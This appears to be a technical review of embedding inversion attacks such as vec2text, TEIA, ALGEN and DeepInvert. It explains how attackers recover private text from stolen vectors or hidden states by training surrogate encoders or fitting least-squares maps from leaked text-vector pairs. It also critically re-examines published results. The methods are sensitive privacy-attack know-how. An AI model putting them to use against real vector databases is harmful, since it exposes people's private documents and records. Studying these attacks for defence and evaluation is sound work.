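# Transfer of trained text inverters across language models, layers and languages

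## What a text inverter is and why it fails on another model

A text inverter is a model that reconstructs a text as best it can from the numbers a language model computed for it. Language models turn text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and many systems store or transmit these vectors instead of the text. A search service, for example, may hold millions of them in a vector database, which is built to find the vectors nearest to a query. Inverters can recover the text from such vectors, at least for short texts. Operators have often treated the vectors as safe to give to third parties because a person can't read a sentence from a list of 768 decimals.

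Attackers can use an inverter to recover private documents, and auditors can use one to find out what information a model carries at some point in its processing. In both cases the inverter is trained on the vectors of one particular model and can recover little from those of any other. Transferring it to a new model requires some method of bridging the difference between the models' vectors, and these methods differ mainly in how much access to the new model they need.

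### From text to hidden states and embeddings

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector and mixes in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. For a text of $T$ tokens, layer $\ell$ produces a table $H^{(\ell)}$ with $T$ rows, one per token, and $d$ columns, where $d$ is often several thousand.

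In models that generate text from left to right, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the tokens before it. Only the last hidden state can depend on the whole text, and the model predicts the next word from it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this type, two different texts almost surely produce different last hidden states. In principle, then, the last hidden state determines the whole text, but the proof gives no efficient way to recover the text from that one state.

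An embedding is a single vector for a whole text, and an encoder is a model that produces one. Many encoders simply average the hidden states of their final layer. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, write this step, known as mean pooling, as

$$e = \frac{\sum_j m_j h_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the final hidden state of token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for real tokens and 0 for the padding that brings texts in a batch to equal length. They then divide $e$ by its own length, so that every embedding has length 1. The size of the result does not depend on the text. GTR-base, an open encoder that appears in much of this research, always returns 768 numbers, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 by default. Developers train encoders to place texts of similar meaning close together, which is what makes the vectors useful for search.

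### How an inverter learns

Training an inverter starts with a large collection of public texts. The builder runs each text $x$ through the encoder and keeps the pair of text and embedding $e$. The inverter, itself a language model, then learns to predict the text one token at a time from the embedding and the tokens so far. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the next-word loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, e)$$

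Each term is the penalty for one token. It is zero if the inverter gave the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. During training the inverter receives the true preceding tokens, but in use it receives its own earlier predictions instead, so an early mistake can lead to later ones.

A language model takes a sequence of token vectors as input, but an embedding is a single vector and may be the wrong size. A small network in front of the inverter therefore converts the embedding into several vectors of the right size. This network and the inverter learn about the encoder only from the training pairs.

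Researchers score the output in several ways. Exact match is the percentage of texts that the inverter reproduces completely. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the original and the reconstruction, allowing gaps, and combines the fraction of each text it covers into one score, given here from 0 to 100. If the original is "the patient has a fever" and the inverter writes "the patient had a high fever", the shared sequence has four words, out of five in the original and six in the reconstruction, and the score is 73. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. Inversion papers usually apply it to the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction. ROUGE-L scores need careful interpretation because a fluent inverter shares common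 words with almost any text and scores above zero even on random vectors.

The same method works on hidden states. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages to feed the last token's hidden state into an unmodified language model. From that single vector, the system recovered about half the tokens of 16-token passages. To check that the output depended on the vector and wasn't just plausible Wikipedia prose, they trained another copy on vectors paired with unrelated passages, which scored 8 on ROUGE-L, compared with 47 for the original.

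### vec2text

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, the standard inverter for a single encoder. It consists of two models of about 235 million parameters each. The first is a plain inverter of the kind just described, and its guesses are close in meaning but wrong in detail. On 32-token Wikipedia passages encoded with GTR-base, its guesses had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target, but none matched exactly.

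The second model, the corrector, improves the guess in rounds. In each round, vec2text sends the current guess to the encoder to get its embedding $\hat{e}$. The corrector receives the target embedding $e$, the guess's embedding $\hat{e}$, the difference $e - \hat{e}$ and the words of the guess, and writes a new version. For training, Morris and colleagues used the first model to guess the training texts, embedded those guesses, and trained the corrector with the usual next-word loss to output the true text. They trained it only on single corrections, but in use it can revise its own output repeatedly.

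One example is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but a birth date of 11 August 1974 and the town of Erlangen, with a cosine similarity of 0.85. The second had the right profession and year but the wrong day and an invented town, with a similarity of 0.99. The third was correct except for a missing comma, which the fourth added.

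After 50 rounds, vec2text reproduced 40.6% of the 32-token passages exactly. This rose to 92.0% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in each round and continues from those whose embeddings are closest to the target. Most of the accuracy depends on feedback from the encoder. In one comparison, after 50 rounds without beam search, a corrector that saw the embeddings of its own guesses reached 52.0%, while one that never saw them reached 4.2%. Inversion can also require many queries. With a beam of eight, the widest that Morris and colleagues tried, each round can produce 64 candidates to embed, so 50 rounds could take about 3,200 queries for one short text.

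*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran the published models and got 94.0% on the same task. The method does worse on long texts. On passages of about 81 tokens embedded with OpenAI's older encoder text-embedding-ada-002, exact match was only 8% in both studies. An inverter can also fail on its own encoder because the texts are not the length it trained on. Morris and colleagues had reached 60.9% on 32-token passages from that encoder with an inverter trained for 32 tokens, which they did not release. When Seputis and colleagues tried the released 128-token version on such passages, it reached only 4.8%.

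Later designs handle long texts better. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed clinical-trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens. After further training on such abstracts, vec2text produced reconstructions with a cosine similarity of 0.77 to the originals, while a larger language model with a trained input network reached 0.87. The two systems inverted embeddings from different encoders, which may explain part of the gap. The vec2text corrector also did not help with hidden states. When Zhao and colleagues adapted vec2text to last-token states, 50 correction steps left ROUGE-L unchanged for one model and lowered it for another.

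### Commercial encoders in 2026

The still-cited 2023 figure of 92% comes from an older encoder under favourable conditions. For a more current reference point, Elaasar and Lopes (November 2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base. For each encoder, they tested 800 texts from each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long, about the length of a one-line question. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces.

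| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Reconstructions that missed an exact match were often close. For text-embedding-3-small, ROUGE-L was 86 on the health-related instructions and 72 on the general ones.

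The GTR-base column shows how much these numbers depend on the attack. In 2023, vec2text recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from this encoder, compared with 9% here. The 2023 inverter was trained on Wikipedia passages cut to the test length and ran 50 rounds with beam search. Elaasar and Lopes trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens and allowed at most five rounds without beam search. In the 2023 experiments, beam search alone raised exact match on text-embedding-ada-002 from 14.8% to 60.9%. The 2026 results therefore come from a fairly modest attack, and a determined attacker would probably do better.

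The 47.4% figure comes from health-related prompts that people wrote for a chatbot, not from medical records. Many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", so the inverter can reconstruct them with less information from the vector. The study did not include a comparison run without the vector, so its results don't show how much the vector contributed and how much the inverter could have guessed. It also used only one training run per encoder and only English text.

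### Why the same inverter fails on another model

Elaasar and Lopes had to train a separate inverter and corrector for each encoder. Training on five GPUs took 32 hours for GTR-base and about 61 hours for each commercial encoder. The most obvious reason for retraining is that an inverter built for embeddings of 768 numbers cannot accept embeddings of 1,536. But even when the sizes match, an inverter fails on another encoder because of how encoders learn.

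The loss that trains an encoder usually depends only on distances or dot products between embeddings, as Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, explain. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine similarity.) Take any matrix $Q$ that rotates or reflects the whole space, so that $Q^\top Q = I$, the matrix that changes nothing. For any two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

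$$(Qu)^\top (Qv) = u^\top Q^\top Q\, v = u^\top v$$

Applying the same rotation to every embedding doesn't change their dot products, so it doesn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't favour one orientation over another, and an encoder's orientation depends on accidents such as its random starting weights.

As a toy example, suppose encoder A represents each text with two numbers, putting texts about cats at (1, 0) and texts about tax at (0, 1). Encoder B uses the same space rotated by 90 degrees, with cats at (0, 1) and tax at (−1, 0). Both encoders keep the two subjects at right angles and work equally well for search. But an inverter trained on A that receives B's vector for a text about cats will write fluent prose about tax, with no hint of a mistake.

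Using the corrector does not solve this, even with queries to B, because it was trained on $e$, $\hat{e}$ and their difference in A's coordinates. In B's coordinates, the difference between two texts points in a direction that in A's coordinates corresponds to some other change of wording. A bad first guess alone would not be an obstacle. In a test by Morris and colleagues, a corrector that started from random tokens reached 50.0% exact match after 20 rounds, against 51.6% from a proper first guess.

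Hidden states inside a language model can similarly be rotated without changing the model's output, as long as later layers undo the rotation. Two layers of the same model also perform different functions, so an inverter trained for layer 10 won't necessarily work at layer 20.

Experiments support this argument, though much of the direct evidence comes from outside text. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) reports that training one small image network several times from scratch produced spaces that differed roughly by a rotation or reflection, and that parts trained on one space did not work on another. Maystre and colleagues retrained a film recommender on successive months of ratings and found that they could not identify similar films by comparing the new vectors directly with the old ones. For text encoders, Jha, Zhang and colleagues found in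 *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) that two models' embeddings of the same text usually have a cosine similarity near zero, except when the models were built from the same base model.

If two spaces differed only by a rotation, finding that rotation would be enough to reuse an inverter, but real spaces differ in more complicated ways. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports experiments with five copies of each of several image networks, identical except for their random starting point. No single type of transformation accounted for all the differences between copies. Encoders from different companies also differ in training data, size and architecture, so how well a simple map between them can work has to be tested.

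### Kinds of access

A person's options for handling the mismatch depend on what access they have. The table lists the kinds of access that matter, where "target" means the model whose vectors they want to turn back into text.

| Access | What the person has | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors only | Embeddings or hidden states, with no texts and no use of the target | A thief with a copy of a vector database from an unknown encoder |
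| Leaked pairs | Some texts together with the target's vectors for them | A thief who can match part of the database to known documents |
| Queries | The ability to send chosen texts to the target and see the vectors | Any customer of a commercial encoder |
| Outputs | The target's generated text or next-word probabilities, but no internal vectors | A user of a chat service |
| Weights | The target model itself | An auditor, or anyone who downloads an open model |

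An attacker who can query the embedding model can generate as many training pairs as they can pay for, and one who has its weights can query it without limit. vec2text needs the target vector, millions of training pairs and further queries during each reconstruction. The pairs are cheap to generate. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens at $35 in 2023 prices.

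An attacker who has only a leaked vector database, and can neither identify nor query the encoder, seems to be in the weakest position. Jha and colleagues study this case. Vectors can also leak without a break-in at the database's owner. Chen and colleagues describe routes that include intercepting traffic between the database and an AI agent, and an insider misconfiguring the database. A thief who learns which commercial encoder made the vectors can query it by paying for an account. Keeping the encoder's name secret is weak protection, because an outsider may be able to work it out. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that an outsider can pick the encoder out of a list of candidates by sending a search system well-chosen queries and noting which documents it returns.

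In split inference, several computers run one large model together, each computing some of the layers and passing hidden states to the next. Nikolaou and colleagues name such shared pipelines as one place where an adversary could obtain hidden states. A participant is better placed to recover text than someone with only one embedding per text, because it sees a vector for every token and holds the weights of at least its own layers. If the model is open, the participant can download the remaining weights.

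An auditor who examines a model with the developer's consent may have everything in the table, often including the original text. The auditor then wants to learn what a hidden state contains, but without transfer, every new model, layer or release would need its own inverter.

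## Imitating the target encoder from leaked pairs of text and vector

Suppose a thief has matched part of a stolen vector database to known documents but cannot query the encoder that produced it. The thief could train an inverter directly on these leaked pairs, but may have only a few thousand, whereas vec2text was trained on millions. The thief can instead use the pairs to build a surrogate encoder, which imitates the target encoder. The surrogate runs on the thief's own computer and can embed any amount of public text. If its vectors are close enough to the target's, an inverter trained on them will also work on the stolen ones.

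Wei-En Chen's master's thesis at National Taiwan University, *Open-World Document Embedding Inversion Attack Under Limited Query Access* (2023), tried an early version of this idea. The attacker could send the target 200 queries and recovered only key terms. At best, 75% of the attack's top five guesses were right. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), from the same laboratory, used no queries and tried to recover whole sentences. Later papers call this attack TEIA. Yu-Hsiang Huang's 2024 thesis of the same title describes it at greater length.

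### Building the surrogate and the inverter

TEIA adds a linear adapter to a public encoder, normally GTR-base, and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The adapter is a trainable matrix that converts the encoder's vectors to the size of the target's. The attacker runs the leaked texts through the encoder and adapter, and adjusts the adapter until its outputs resemble the leaked vectors.

Two losses measure the resemblance. For a batch of $N$ leaked texts, let $E_P$ be the table of the target's vectors, with one row of $d$ numbers per text, and let $E_S$ be the surrogate's table for the same texts. The pointwise loss is the mean squared difference between matching entries:

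$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \frac{1}{Nd}\,\lVert E_P - E_S \rVert_F^2$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ means the sum of all squared entries. The pairwise loss compares how the texts relate to each other. The attacker computes the cosine similarity between every two texts in the batch, once with the target's vectors and once with the surrogate's. This gives two $N \times N$ tables, $Q_P$ and $Q_S$, and the loss is

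$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\lVert Q_P - Q_S \rVert_F^2$$

Because rotations leave cosine similarities unchanged, only the pointwise loss can correct a wrong orientation. The pairwise loss helps the surrogate match the target's similarities between texts.

Both losses need texts whose target vectors the attacker knows. To improve the surrogate on other texts, TEIA adds a discriminator $C$, a small network that receives a vector and estimates the probability that it came from the real target. The real vectors come from the leaked pairs, and the imitations come from a larger external collection of public text. Training follows the objective

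$$\min_{\text{adapter}}\;\max_{C}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \text{target}}\big[\log C(e)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \text{surrogate}}\big[\log\big(1 - C(e)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over vectors of the given kind. The discriminator and the adapter take turns. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds of vector apart, and the adapter learns to make that harder. This has a drawback if the external texts cover other subjects than the leaked ones. The discriminator can then separate the vectors by subject, and the adapter comes under pressure to hide a difference that a faithful imitation would show.

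The inverter is DialoGPT-small, a language model built for dialogue. It is trained with the usual next-word loss on the leaked texts paired with their real vectors and the external texts paired with their surrogate vectors. Because there are few leaked texts, the attacker has a chatbot write five variants of each, replacing no more than two words with synonyms. The adapter, discriminator and inverter train together for about 15 hours. After that, the attacker needs only the inverter to recover text from a stolen vector.

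### Results against direct training

Huang attacked three encoders: OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and two open ones, Sentence-BERT (SBERT) and Sentence-T5. The texts came from QNLI (questions and answers based on Wikipedia), IMDB film reviews and AG News. From each collection, 8,000 randomly chosen texts, with their vectors, served as the leaked pairs. Huang compared TEIA with direct training, which trains the same DialoGPT model on the leaked pairs alone. The table gives ROUGE-L for direct training, then for TEIA.

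| Texts | Average words | ada-002 | SBERT | Sentence-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 18 | 14.3 → 22.3 | 12.6 → 19.3 | 14.6 → 19.9 |
| IMDB | 21 | 11.3 → 19.9 | 11.4 → 16.9 | 11.0 → 15.7 |
| AG News | 28 | 6.1 → 12.7 | 5.4 → 10.7 | 5.8 → 10.4 |

TEIA did better in all nine cases, by 4.6 to 8.6 points, but its scores are still low. Huang does not report the inverter's score on random vectors. As a rough comparison, Chen and colleagues' inverter for ALGEN scored 7 on random vectors, though with different texts. The direct results on news are below 7, and TEIA's are only a few points above it.

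The reconstructions preserved meaning better than wording. On QNLI with ada-002, the cosine similarity between the SBERT embeddings of the original and the reconstruction rose from 0.28 to 0.48. In Huang's printed examples, the year in a question about Nigeria's population changed from 2009 to 2011, and a question about an Air Force base in Tucson became one about a military airport. These examples are much closer to their originals than the average score suggests.

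For every target, ROUGE-L was lower on the collections with longer sentences, though the collections also differ in subject and vocabulary. Even the news texts are short compared with the passages in many document databases.

In the table, the external texts came from the same collection as the leaked ones. Huang repeated the attacks with PersonaChat, a set of small-talk conversations, as the external text. With SBERT as the target, ROUGE-L fell only from 19.3 to 18.0 on QNLI and from 10.7 to 9.8 on news, and stayed at 16.9 on film reviews. An attacker therefore does not need external text on the same subject as the texts under attack, although the leaked pairs still came from the same collection as those texts.

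Huang also tried adding random noise to the vectors as a defence. This weakened both attacks, but enough noise to weaken them substantially also made the vectors much less useful. A classifier that used them to sort film reviews into positive and negative dropped from 92% accuracy to below 60%.

### How much the imitation contributes

Huang removed parts of TEIA one at a time, using QNLI texts, to find out which ones mattered. The table shows ROUGE-L with 500 and with 8,000 leaked pairs.

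| Training | 500 pairs | 8,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked pairs only | 6.2 | 12.6 |
| With external text and an untrained surrogate | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| With the discriminator | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| With the pointwise and pairwise losses | 12.5 | 19.8 |
| With all of them | 13.7 | 19.3 |

With 8,000 pairs, about two thirds of the improvement over direct training (half when measured by cosine similarity) came from adding external text through a surrogate that had not learned to imitate the target. The surrogate's vectors were in the wrong coordinates, so the benefit probably came from extra training in generating this kind of sentence. The discriminator helped when pairs were scarce, but with 8,000 pairs, adding it to the other two losses lowered the score slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

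In a separate comparison, adding the chatbot's rewritten texts raised ROUGE-L from 14.9 to 17.8. Huang does not state whether the direct attack used them too. If it didn't, they account for part of TEIA's advantage.

Huang also compared TEIA with an "oracle" version that used the target's real vectors for the external texts, as if the imitation were perfect. TEIA reached about 50% of the oracle's cosine similarity with 2,000 leaked pairs and over 70% with 8,000. On QNLI with 8,000 pairs, it reached 0.48, or 77% of the oracle's score, so the oracle scored about 0.62. These percentages overstate the benefit of imitation, because direct training, which involves no imitation, already reaches about half of the oracle's score on QNLI. More external text did not close the gap. Going from 8,000 to 50,000 texts raised the cosine similarity from 0.40 to 0.49, but going to 100,000 added nothing.

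The choice of public encoder as the surrogate hardly mattered. Huang tried ada-002, SBERT and Sentence-T5 for each of the three targets, and for any one target the best and worst differed by at most 0.018 in cosine similarity. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which encoder produced the vectors.

When TEIA's surrogate is built on the target encoder itself, the ideal adapter leaves the vectors unchanged, and the attack should do as well as the oracle. But with ada-002 as both the surrogate's encoder and the target, TEIA reached only 0.49, about the same as with the other encoders. The problem was therefore probably in how the adapter was trained. Solving for the matrix in one step by least squares, as ALGEN does, would have found the perfect adapter from 8,000 pairs.

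### The clinical notes

Huang took 4,000 notes from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified records from intensive care units. Huang cut each note to its first sentence and used these sentences for the leaked pairs, with SBERT as the target encoder and PersonaChat as the external text. Huang then used a program that recognises medical terms to identify personal details in the notes, and counted how many the inverter recovered.

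| Detail | Direct training | TEIA |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.8% | 98.8% |
| Sex | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Disease | 19.4% | 79.1% |
| Symptom | 22.2% | 79.5% |
| Medical history | 17.5% | 65.4% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. By a simple word count, the three reconstructed notes printed in Huang would score 88 to 94 on ROUGE-L. The average on QNLI was 18, with the same target, the same external text and twice as many leaked pairs. It would be surprising if the inverter had learned from small talk to reproduce a heart measurement of 45–50% and the abbreviation "pcm/icd" exactly.

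The few errors suggest an explanation. In the first note, "history" became "past". In the second, "female" became "woman" and "altered" became "different". In the third, "known" became "identified" and "increasing" became "worsening". The attacker asks the chatbot to make the same kind of change when it rewrites the leaked texts, replacing no more than two words per sentence with synonyms. The attacker can't obtain the target's vectors for the rewritten sentences, so each presumably keeps the vector of its original. An inverter trained this way would learn to output a lightly reworded copy of a note when given the note's vector. The capital letters also fit this explanation. The original notes and the direct attack's versions begin in lower case, but two of TEIA's three begin with a capital "This", as a chatbot's rewriting might.

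Having the test notes, or rewritten copies of them, in the training data would explain all this. Neither the paper nor the thesis states that Huang kept them out. The poor result of direct training is some evidence against such an overlap, because an inverter trained on the test notes should have recovered more than 8% of the ages. But direct training may have been too brief for that, or the training data may have included only the rewritten copies.

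The 98.8% figure is therefore not good evidence that a thief could read unseen patient records. Settling the question would require repeating the experiment on notes from patients who do not appear in the leaked pairs. The results on the three public collections are a better guide, since their low scores give no sign of memorised text. They show that an attacker gets more out of a few thousand leaked pairs with a surrogate than with direct training, and can often learn what a sentence was about.

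### Later tests and later surrogates

In a review of inversion attacks, Raelijohn and colleagues list TEIA as the only attack that needs no access to the encoder, although ALGEN can also work from leaked pairs alone. Most later research has tried to reduce the number of pairs needed. *LAGO* (2025), which extends ALGEN to attacks across languages, treats even 8,000 pairs as more than an attacker is likely to have.

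In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave TEIA 1,000 pairs from general web pages and tested it on different kinds of text, namely web search passages from MS MARCO and biomedical articles from PubMed. Across four target encoders, TEIA's ROUGE-L was between 5 and 7, about what an inverter might get from random vectors. ALGEN scored 14 to 16 under the same conditions.

The smaller number of pairs can't fully explain this, since TEIA scored 13.7 in Huang's experiments with only 500 pairs. The mismatch between the leaked pairs and the texts under attack is a more likely cause. A thief who can match text to vectors only for the public web pages in a database, but wants to read its private medical files, would face the same problem. Something may also have gone wrong in the rerun, because the cosine similarity between TEIA's output and the originals was close to zero for every encoder.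 On one encoder, vec2text scored about 0.5 even though its output shared hardly more words with the originals than TEIA's did, which suggests that TEIA's output there was not even ordinary prose.

Imitation works much better when the attacker can query the target for more pairs. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports training versions of BERT, an older open language model, to copy commercial encoders, using vectors returned by the companies' services. The copies performed well in search, but search is an easier test than inversion, since a copy would do well even if its vectors were rotated relative to the target's.

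Attackers can also use imitations to recover text from hidden states. *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) studies services in which the customer's device converts a prompt into one vector per token and scrambles the vectors before sending them to a server. The server, which runs the rest of the model, is the attacker. It knows the model's architecture but not the customer's secret settings, such as a private reordering of the vocabulary. It has no leaked pairs, so it runs its own copies of the scrambled model with its own random settings and trains an inverter on those copies.

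An inverter trained on a single copy learns that copy's peculiarities. With a scrambling method called ObfusLM, accuracy on the real vectors fell as training went on. DeepInvert therefore trains its inverter on several copies with different settings. It also trains on the customer's scrambled vectors, without their text. For each prompt, it hides a few of the token vectors in one version and more in another, and trains the inverter to predict similar words for both.

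DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of tokens from film reviews scrambled with ObfusLM, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. It recovered 80.4% from medical exam questions given to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one printed example, it got the patient's age, sex and antidepressant right but the temperature and pulse wrong.

TEIA does not use target vectors whose text is unknown. The only real vectors its discriminator receives are those in the leaked pairs, although an attacker who had stolen a whole database would have many more. Adding them might improve the surrogate, but DeepInvert's success is only weak evidence for this, because its attacker had a vector for every token and knew the model's architecture.

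## Mapping one embedding space onto another with a few leaked pairs

TEIA adjusts a public encoder until its vectors resemble the target's, and trains a new inverter for each target. ALGEN, an attack by Chen and colleagues, instead converts the target's vectors into the public encoder's coordinates, using a matrix that can be computed from leaked pairs in a single step. The attacker can therefore train one inverter on the public encoder and reuse it unchanged for other targets.

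The technique is older than inversion attacks. Chen and colleagues trace it to 2013 translation work that fitted a matrix to map one language's word vectors onto another's, using a bilingual dictionary as the list of pairs. ALGEN uses the leaked texts instead of a dictionary.

### How ALGEN works

The public encoder is the encoder half of FLAN-T5-small, an open language model whose embeddings contain 512 numbers. Chen and colleagues embedded 150,000 English texts from MultiHPLT, a collection of web pages, and trained the model's other half, the decoder, to reproduce each text from its embedding. This took three hours on one GPU and used no data from any target.

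The attacker then needs leaked pairs. Suppose there are $b$ of them, and the target's vectors have $m$ numbers each. Let $X$ be the table of the target's vectors, with $b$ rows and $m$ columns. The attacker runs the same texts through FLAN-T5 to get a table $Y$ with $b$ rows and 512 columns. The goal is an alignment map, a matrix $W$ for which $XW$ is as close as possible to $Y$. Least squares measures the mismatch by adding up all the squared errors:

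$$J(W) = \lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2$$

The slope of this function with respect to $W$ is

$$\nabla J(W) = -2X^\top (Y - XW)$$

Because $J$ is bowl-shaped, it is smallest where the slope is zero, which means that $X^\top X W = X^\top Y$. If $X^\top X$ has an inverse, the solution is

$$W = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each column of $W$ holds the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression that predicts one of FLAN-T5's 512 numbers from all of the target's numbers. The map can rotate, stretch and skew the space, and it can change the number of dimensions, for example from 1,536 to 512. It can't correct nonlinear differences between the two spaces.

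To read a stolen vector $v$, the attacker computes $vW$ and passes the result to the decoder. None of this requires querying the target encoder.

### A worked example

Suppose both encoders use only two numbers per text, and the attacker has two leaked pairs. The target's vectors for the two texts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the public encoder's vectors for them are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Then

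$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Since $X$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives $W = Y$, a rotation by about 53 degrees. If the attacker now steals the vector (0.6, 0.8), whose text is unknown, the map converts it to

$$0.6 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 0.8 \times (-0.8,\ 0.6) = (-0.28,\ 0.96)$$

The decoder can invert this vector because it is in the public encoder's coordinates. Without the map, the decoder would have output the first leaked text, whose vector in those coordinates is (0.6, 0.8).

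Now suppose the attacker has only the pair that links (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The matrix $X^\top X$ has no inverse, because the pair carries no information about the target's other coordinate. Many matrices fit the one pair perfectly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest entries, which the pseudo-inverse of $X$, written $X^+$, provides through $W = X^+ Y$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

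This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. It turns a target vector $(p, q)$ into $p \times (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and drops $q$. The stolen vector becomes (0.36, 0.48), which points in the same direction as the leaked text's vector. Every other target vector with a positive first number is also mapped to this direction. Once the attacker scales the results to length 1, as ALGEN does with its embeddings, the decoder receives the same input for all these texts.

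In higher dimensions too, the printed formula needs at least as many independent pairs as the target's vectors have numbers. Chen and colleagues used at most 1,000 pairs in their main experiments, which is enough for encoders that output 768 numbers but not for OpenAI's, which output 1,536 and 3,072. They describe the formula as a pseudo-inverse, and they must have computed one for OpenAI's encoders. *LAGO*, which treats ALGEN as a special case of its method, instead adds a small penalty on large entries of $W$. This replaces $X^\top X$ with $X^\top X + \lambda I$, which always has an inverse when $\lambda$ is positive.

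Because $W = X^+ Y$, a mapped vector $vW$ is always a weighted sum of the rows of $Y$, the public encoder's embeddings of the leaked texts. With ten pairs, the attacker must approximate the embedding of every stolen text by combining ten known embeddings. More pairs allow closer approximations, and leaked texts on the same subject as the stolen ones probably help more than leaked texts on another subject.

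### Results with 1,000 pairs

Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN on 200 further texts from MultiHPLT. The table gives ROUGE-L scores with 1,000 leaked pairs. For comparison, they trained vec2text on the same pairs for the four open encoders. The table shows the better of its results with and without the corrector.

| Target encoder | Numbers per vector | vec2text | ALGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 768 | 17.4 | 45.8 |
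| mT5 | 768 | 17.2 | 43.4 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 1,536 | not tested | 41.5 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | not tested | 41.3 |
| Multilingual BERT | 768 | 17.0 | 39.9 |
| GTR-base | 768 | 10.3 | 38.3 |

vec2text has to learn both how to write and how to read the target's vectors from the leaked pairs. ALGEN's decoder learns to write from public text, so the leaked pairs only have to determine the map.

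The decoder scored 54.2 when it received FLAN-T5's own embeddings without a map. This is the practical ceiling for the attack, and using the map lowers the score by 8 to 16 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decoder is the main bottleneck. It belongs to a very small model, so a larger decoder might well raise all the scores.

Scores rose quickly with the number of pairs up to 1,000 and changed little between 2,000 and 8,000. The table shows ROUGE-L for two of the encoders.

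| Leaked pairs | mT5 | text-embedding-ada-002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 30 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| 100 | 26.4 | 23.8 |
| 500 | 40.0 | 37.7 |
| 1,000 | 43.4 | 41.5 |

With up to 100 pairs, the map reproduced the vectors of the leaked texts perfectly but did worse on new texts, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The penalty $\lambda$ made little difference when it was small and lowered the scores when it was large.

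### Whether one pair is enough

Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that a single leaked pair suffices for "a partially successful inversion attack", based on a ROUGE-L of about 10. The decoder scored 7.1 on random vectors (the random floor), so one pair seems to add about two points of real information.

But even those two points probably contain no information about the individual texts. With one pair, the map sends every vector along the direction of the one leaked text, so the decoder should write the same sentence every time. This would explain why the score was exactly 9.27 for both mT5 and text-embedding-ada-002, since two unrelated encoders would be unlikely to get identical scores unless the decoder's output was the same for both. It would also explain why the score stayed at 9.27 for all six values of $\lambda$ that Chen and colleagues tried, because with one pair $\lambda$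 changes only the length of the mapped vector, not its direction.

If so, an attacker would score 9.3 by guessing one ordinary web sentence for every stolen vector. This is higher than the random floor because random vectors can make the decoder produce stranger text than a real embedding would. Fitting the map to mismatched pairs of text and vector, much as Zhao and colleagues did for their network, would give a stricter floor. Without that floor, the scores of 18 for ten pairs are hard to interpret, since a blend of ten embeddings may also produce fairly generic text. The scores for 500 and 1,000 pairs are too high for this to be a concern.

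The floor also depends on the texts. In tests of defences, Chen and colleagues measured ROUGE-L floors of 12.4 on SNLI, a collection of short and simple sentences, 6.6 on film reviews and 5.0 on tweets. A score of 12 would therefore be meaningful on tweets but not on SNLI, where it falls below the floor.

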